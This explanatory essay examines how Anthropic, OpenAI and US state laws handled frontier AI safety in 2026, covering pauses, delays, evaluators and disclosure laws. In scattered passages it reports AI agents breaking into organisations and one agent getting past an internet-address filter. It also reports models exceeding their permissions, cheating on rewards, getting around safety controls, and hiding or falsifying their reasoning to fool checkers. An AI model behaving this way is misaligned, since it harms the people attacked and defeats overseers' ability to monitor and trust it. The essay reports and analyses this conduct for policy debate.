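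The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He sympathises with how hard it is to list every danger threshold but thinks it a bad sign if a company cannot name any. His main complaint is that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for a release, and decides for itself what counts as one. A company that has to convince only itself can always do so if the release matters enough to it. Publishing the argument lets outsiders criticise it, but they can criticise only what the company chose to include, and the model may already be on sale.

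The condition about a lead weakens the promise more than it may seem to. Suppose three companies each say they will halt a dangerous project only if they are six months ahead. If they are two months apart, none halts, however dangerous the models are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition would seldom hold. But a company that would not stop alone is more honest if it says so, and regulators can then plan for it.

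Even the old pledge had exceptions. From 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that endangered the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, contains a similar exception. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

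OpenAI's exception depends on a competitor's release, which anyone can see. Anthropic's lead over its competitors is harder to establish, because it depends partly on unreleased models. But under a clause like OpenAI's, one careless company could give a second a reason to lower its standards, which could then give a third the same excuse.

A shared commitment would avoid this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. This reverses the order of Anthropic's original pledge, since a company would have to reach the safety milestone before training a model beyond the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this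 would help, though less than other ways of slowing down. They point out that a developer could cheat by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would score as weak because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still consider a numerical limit harder to cheat than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, which is close to what Anthropic adopted in February.

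### OpenAI's stops, from August to December

No regulator ordered any of OpenAI's pauses. On 7 August, 18 days after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused all internal work on Astra except work that met stricter controls.

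On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

The Critical rating should have been the hardest test of OpenAI's commitments. Under the company's framework, a model is rated Critical only if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first gave the rating on 1 September, to Astra, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later.

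Only 27 days had passed since OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical. That could have been long enough to build good safeguards, but OpenAI itself rated the danger, wrote the standard for the safeguards and judged that it had met the standard. It was also revising its safety rules at the time, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Most customers therefore received the model without the ability that had earned it the rating. This restriction costs OpenAI much less than withholding the whole model, but it depends on the filters continuing to block those requests.

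The September pause was broader, and its extent is harder to establish. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to the 20 September incident. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

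OpenAI's sentence is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to everything in the list, pretraining could have continued, since a model learning to predict text uses no tools. If it applies only to inference (running a trained model), all training of the most capable models stopped. News reports mostly described a halt to training. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave no criterion that outsiders could measure.

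News outlets reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns from OpenAI's researchers. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stick to what it had permission to do.

The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra was about the model's behaviour, while its predecessor's Critical rating was about abilities. A capability threshold might not have caught the problem, because two models can be equally good at hacking even if only one does it without being asked. OpenAI's researchers noticed the difference and managers acted on it, which is one reason to leave room for judgement.

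By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. OpenAI must therefore have resumed at least the testing needed for that release within about ten weeks of the September pause. The public would learn most from results from the same test on both models, which would show whether OpenAI had corrected GPT-6.1's behaviour or had added filters that stop its worst consequences.

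### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026 after discovering that Claude models had broken into three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. Anthropic decided which environments counted as risky and when to use them again. It continued to release models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

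The announcement of 30 November caused more confusion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delayed release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and the Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training. The Scripps News headline referred to releases, but the article described delays to both release and training.

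Amodei's essay settles the question, because he reports separate decisions and gives separate reasons for them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on training, and Johnson quotes the passages on release and staff use.

| What Anthropic held back | Which model | Why | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | The next model | To protect its weights better and improve its alignment | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
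| General release | New frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough | When the classifiers improve |
| Full use by staff | One frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Use in capability research | Each new model that advances the frontier | To slow the use of AI to build better AI | 14 days after training |

The six weeks apply only to pretraining a model that did not yet exist, so they cannot have delayed a finished one. The hold on general release could turn out shorter or longer. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold either began after that or covered other models.

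"At least six weeks, from November to January" is also imprecise. A six-week delay ending on 1 January would have begun on 20 November. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, the delay would be almost nine weeks. Either way, much of the delay was still to come when Amodei announced it.

Anthropic had decided on a delay well before the essay. Tech Trenches found the delay in the share prospectus of 26 October, where the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard its weights against theft. In November Amodei added the quality of the model's alignment as a reason. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision. The prospectus supports this only indirectly, by showing that the company had a security reason at the time.

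During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News adds that the company is setting up new computing systems to protect the weights. These steps matter more than the date, because if Anthropic changed nothing during the delay, it would face the same danger in January.

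A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might be ordinary scheduling, since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining several models and might now need its computers for their later training. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would likely produce a whistleblower. That is a reasonable answer if the claim was an outright lie, since many employees would know about it, but a weaker one if the claim was true and the delay hardly disadvantaged the company.

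In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) tried to estimate what the delay would achieve, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In that model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The small effect makes sense if researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, because the later run then starts from a better position. The delay is more useful for gaining time to protect the weights than for slowing AI down.

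### Fourteen days before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic's waiting period addresses a feedback loop in which a new model helps researchers write code and design experiments, so they produce a better model sooner, which then helps even more. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use it immediately for work on safety, alignment and security. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days.

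The rule has more effect as the loop speeds up. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 13 weeks and cannot begin the next one without the latest model's help. A two-week wait would make each cycle about 15 per cent longer. If the cycle were four weeks, the same wait would make it 50 per cent longer. These figures are upper limits, because in practice researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait.

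In Lifland's model, the 14-day rule has a larger effect than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in force throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are midpoints of very wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A company that applied the rule only to major models could make many small improvements without waiting.

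The exemption for safety work is sensible, since the newest model may be the best tool for finding faults in itself. But safety work is often hard to separate from capability work. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it both safer and a better programmer. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or record which projects used the new model. A log of those projects would be easy to keep, and without one an outsider would have to take the company's word for how it used the model.

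### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's answer to such doubts is to bring in embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines them as a team from outside the company with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, bringing in these evaluators was the one step that Anthropic promised to take whatever others did.

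Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could talk directly to staff and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding because it was unfavourable. The article also notes that letting others watch is different from slowing down, and that in September Amodei made every real slowdown depend on other companies or governments. The November delay partly answers this criticism, since Anthropic made it alone.

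OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. By December OpenAI had announced an arrangement that thezvi described as at least some form of embedded evaluation.

Evaluators working inside an AI company can check things that nobody can see from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* illustrates this with the nuclear test ban of 1963. The treaty covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions, but an evaluator inside could tell the difference. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*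 quotes Amodei's claim that evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

METR's review of Anthropic is one example of what this kind of access can produce. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October, then published its findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches, the main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If the central estimates are right, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old speed.

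No outsider could have made this estimate without access. It was awkward for a company two weeks from its stock market debut, because it supported the fear that AI development was getting ahead of its developers, but METR published it. However, METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since details of how it trains models would help competitors, but readers cannot tell whether the redactions hid trade secrets or evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

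METR measured the speed of progress but had no power to rule on whether Anthropic should train its next model. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing. METR can only publish, and it needs the company's permission to come back. Evaluators can therefore make a company's judgement more honest, but the company still decides. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

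### Staff who doubt the unreleased models

Employees know more about unreleased models than outsiders do. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

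The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models are better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, which can include getting around safety controls. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy whoever is checking. If so, a company's own evidence that a model is safe becomes less reliable as the model becomes more capable, and even well-meaning managers could approve a dangerous release.

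Mills does not name the sources, and two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff. Worried people are also more likely to speak to a reporter. The article is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, including among people with direct knowledge, but it cannot show how many employees share these fears or whether the fears are justified. Its technical claims are more believable because they fit the investigators' finding in the summer that agents recognised an attack as unethical and took part anyway.

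Some of these insiders also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and mentioned the delay to pretraining, six days before Amodei's essay.

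The two companies and outside researchers had also discussed whether to keep future frontier models internal and never release them. Anthropic's spokesperson gave the best reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. A company that kept its best model to itself would also have a strong reason to use it to build the next one. Customers, independent researchers and rival companies often find faults that a developer missed, and they couldn't examine a model that was never released.

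Anthropic's reply is also a reason to doubt that its own hold on general release is a complete precaution. The company seems to accept this, because it also limited staff use of one model. But outsiders can see staff use least, whereas customers can at least notice when a company withholds a product.

### Money and competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI make these decisions about models they sell. Anthropic raised $81bn in its share offering in November, and it warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. In October, Amodei wrote on X that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic had therefore accepted a competitive setback at least once. Tech Trenches replies that the products earning money this quarter arrived on schedule, while the delays affected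 a training run that nobody outside could see and some later launches.

Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, gaining 15.9 per cent on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. For a company worth about $1.3tn, that is a gain of roughly $200bn. It is not clear how much of the rise came from the essay, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, and funds that follow them had to buy the shares.

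The rise could mean that investors value caution, since one serious accident might hurt Anthropic far more than a six-week delay. It could also mean that they expected the delay to have little effect. A company whose shares rise when it announces a short delay has a reason to announce one, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long halt.

Competitors are a more direct pressure. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a version of the argument against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that things will go well if they build the most powerful AI first, and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping for good would then make a good outcome less likely, so it would be a bad choice even for someone terrified by a one-in-five chance of disaster.

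The same figures can support a shorter pause. Suppose a delay would raise Anthropic's own chance of success from 80 to 85 per cent, but might let a competitor take the lead. The delay is worth it if the chance of losing the lead is below 20 per cent. With a lead of several months, a six-week delay could easily meet that condition, but an open-ended pause probably could not.

This reasoning is weak because every company can use it. Each developer thinks it is more careful than the others, so each concludes that it should stay ahead. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Lifland disputes the assumption that a little more time would make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore an international agreement. If he is right, a six-week delay could never have provided much safety,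 so an American company that delays that long gives up little safety by worrying about competitors.

China is the competitor that comes up most often. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of an AI race, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. In the model, the pursuer stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. This is a reason to tell Chinese developers about incidents, which a company can do without slowing down.

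A delayed release may also help Chinese developers less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American developers and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn partly by training their own models on the answers of released American ones, so they learn less from an unreleased model. If copying saves them six months and American companies delay each release by an extra six months, the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American companies' computing power, or on their use of AI to automate research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

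This does not help Anthropic against OpenAI, which does its own frontier research and doesn't need to wait for Anthropic's releases. The two companies are at most a few months apart, so either could lose its lead by holding back one model for as long as Anthropic held back Mythos.

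## California's SB 1047 and the disclosure laws that followed

A law that bound both Anthropic and OpenAI would ease this pressure. California's legislature passed such a bill in August 2024, almost two years before the break-ins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker one, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. Many supporters of these laws think disclosure should come first and lawmakers can write binding rules once they have evidence of what goes wrong.

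### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100m in computing. The smallest computing cluster the bill regulated, which could perform 10^20 calculations a second, would need at least eleven and a half days to reach 10^26. A company that spent more than $10m on heavily retraining someone else's covered model would also have counted as a developer.

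The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics' fear that such a threshold would become obsolete, covering routine models while missing smaller ones that reached dangerous abilities more efficiently. The bill addressed only the first problem. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the number of calculations every year, so it could have exempted routine models. But the $100m limit would have changed only with inflation, so a model that cost $90m to train would have stayed exempt however dangerous it was.

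The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

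Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

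The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded, so companies that published their weights could still meet the requirement. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut off their access.

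A second set of duties applied before the developer used the model for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not use or release the model. A company would therefore have had to meet these duties even before internal deployment, such as letting its own programmers write code with the model.

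Each developer would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

SB 1047's restriction on release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was evaluating its models at the time. The reporting duty might have helped. OpenAI discovered on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken over its internal software store, so a report would have reached the Attorney General by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. But the bill counted unrequested behaviour as an incident only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. An official would also have needed to understand the report and act on it within three days.

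### When the state could have sued

Early versions of the bill gave the state more power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state entity that would oversee the development of the models the bill covered. The Attorney General could also have sought penalties for violations that harmed nobody. In August, legislators dropped the entity but kept a nine-member board to approve regulations. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, as in negligence law.

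Under the final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek the main penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that wrote a poor protocol but caused no such harm or threat would not have faced it. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. If the computing cost $100m, the maximum was $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones.

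The amendments narrowed the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred, but did not end it. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) under a clause with no mention of harm. The state could therefore have tried to block a dangerous release in advance, but it would have had to persuade a judge. A penalty could also follow from harm much smaller than a critical harm. If OpenAI had broken one of its duties under the bill, the theft of Hugging Face's private code might have been enough for a penalty.

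Some clauses would have corrected weaknesses in liability that Shavell identified. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that a critical harm could be traced to the model that caused it, which would have helped victims who did not know whom to sue. Courts could have held a group of companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted liability onto customers.

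### Anthropic's letters and Newsom's veto

Many of the August amendments followed a letter Anthropic sent the legislature in July. The company offered to support the bill if legislators moved it from pre-harm enforcement towards deterrence. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and let the companies work out how to prevent them. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

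Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could still have penalised a company before harm occurred if the company failed to write, publish or carry out a safety plan, lied about its plan, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The company would have decided what the plan contained.

Legislators adopted much of this, including the clause on safety plans. Under the final bill, a court would have considered whether a developer's plan was better or worse than its competitors' plans. This would have put pressure on the least careful company, but much less pressure on any company if every plan was poor. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this.

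Wiener argued that the bill demanded little that was new. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes him calling it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which makes his defence look better in hindsight. SB 1047 would have let the company rewrite its protocol but would have barred it from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

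Supporters could answer with Shavell's point that damages do not deter a company that could never pay them. Anthropic's proposal was better suited to accidents whose damages a rich developer could pay than to the mass casualties that had prompted the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that regulating models by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and would apply strict standards even to a large model doing something trivial.

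Governor Newsom's veto message supported early rules in principle. He wrote that "proactive guardrails should be implemented", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), but he wanted them based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Those objections may explain part of his decision, but his complaint about the bill's focus on model size was reasonable. He was less clear about how the state would get the evidence it needed while developers could decide what to disclose.

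### Amodei's defence of waiting

Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could already see that AI might one day misbehave dangerously on its own or help people make biological weapons, but it could not tell what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because he thought a law written then might have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers.

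His evidence is Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter are likely to end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while the list omits some of the largest risks. He says that Anthropic has seen this happen several times. A legislature cannot rewrite a law as easily as a company can rewrite its policy.

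Amodei gives no example, but Claude Mythos Preview may be one. Anthropic's policy had not required the company to withhold that model over its hacking ability. The example also weakens his case against SB 1047, because the bill listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms and barred any release that posed an unreasonable risk of them. In 2024, legislators had therefore covered a danger that Anthropic's own policy did not adequately address in 2026.

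SB 1047 set a general standard rather than specifying which tests to run or which filters to install, so that standard had no list of precautions to go out of date. The drawback is that a developer cannot be sure what will satisfy a court. A nervous company might also produce documents mainly to protect itself in a lawsuit, which would waste effort too. The objection to fixed lists is sound, but it applies only to parts of the bill, such as the annual audits and signed statements.

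### SB 53 and the terms of disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

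SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations but drops the cost test. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model. Those that earned more than $500m in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

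Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths or injuries that follow loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Even if what OpenAI discovered on 5 July had met this definition, the report would not have been due until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

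A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1m per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. If publishing an alarming test result would delay a launch and cost the company $60m, a $1m penalty would give it little financial reason to publish. The company might still publish to protect its reputation, or because it feared an employee would reveal the result.

SB 53's revenue test is meant to spare small companies, but it places the fewest duties on the developers that liability deters least. A start-up with one powerful model and few assets doesn't have to publish a framework.

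SB 53 also contains only half of what Anthropic requested in 2024. Companies must publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, but the law omits the clause that would have made a poor plan count against them after a catastrophe. Private citizens cannot sue a developer for breaking the disclosure rules. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill by dropping safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. The Carnegie Endowment sees the same shift from liability towards transparency in other states' bills. Anthropic had argued that the state could leave precautions to companies because liability would make them careful, but California did so without strengthening liability.

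### How New York dropped its bar on unsafe deployment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The version it passed was closer to SB 1047 and barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to align it with California's law. The amendments removed the bar and cut the maximum penalties to $1m and $3m. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws now have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement.

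The original RAISE Act could have made it illegal for a company to release a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous. The final version allows the release as long as the company describes the danger honestly and follows its own published framework.

Illinois went further in one respect, requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* identifies it as the first state law to require such audits. The public will see a redacted summary of each audit, and state officials will get the full report.

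| Law | Bars release at unreasonable risk | Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Annual outside audit | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | 72 hours | Yes | Never took effect |
| RAISE, as first passed | Yes | 72 hours | No | Replaced before taking effect |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days | No | January 2026 |
| RAISE, final text | No | 72 hours | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | Yes | January 2028 |

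The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily while one that promised more could fail. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, because outsiders can compare them and criticise the vague ones. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which does not depend on what the company chose to promise.

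The audits will also be of little use if a developer can hire a lenient auditor. California's auditing laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, grew out of proposals to deal with this. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the Attorney General to approve private bodies that could certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some injury claims. This exchange of outside scrutiny for protection from liability is close to what Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend. Its value would have depended on how strict the private bodies were, since they would have competed for developers' business.

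These three laws apply to few companies and differ mostly in their deadlines. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet all three, so companies' frequent complaint that state laws conflict is weak here. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, a representative of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warns that conflicting laws will hurt start-ups. But OpenAI has endorsed the three laws' shared approach as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState.

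### The first year of SB 53

The fullest assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It explains the law as a division of labour. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify what the companies claim.

The first half of this is in place, at least on paper, because large developers must now by law publish frameworks and test results. The second half is mostly still to come. Ziosi and colleagues say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. In their view, the state still has to decide basic matters, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should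 sort incident reports.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds similar gaps. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change what it does, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone breaks the law. An employer that punishes a whistleblower risks only $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for SB 53's other violations. The public may never see the incident reports themselves, and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge whether developers are reporting what they should.

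Supporters of the law would say that it has done what they wanted. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step". They know the subject well, but some of them have a stake in it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group that Newsom convened after the veto and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

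California's most forceful response to the 2026 break-ins came from an investigation, not a disclosure. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) reports that he served the company with a subpoena on 29 September. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents it would not choose to publish, but Bonta served this one only after a victim had detected the attack and OpenAI had admitted responsibility.

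On 18 November 2026, almost 26 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his administration announced plans for mandatory AI safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state recommended laws on safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and the state's response to emergencies. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

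### Whether legislatures can keep up

Shakeel Hashim had argued early in 2026, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, that this sequence would be too slow. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. Amodei thought that extremely powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Hashim asks why anyone should expect legislators to pass much stricter rules in less than a year when a modest disclosure law took almost three.

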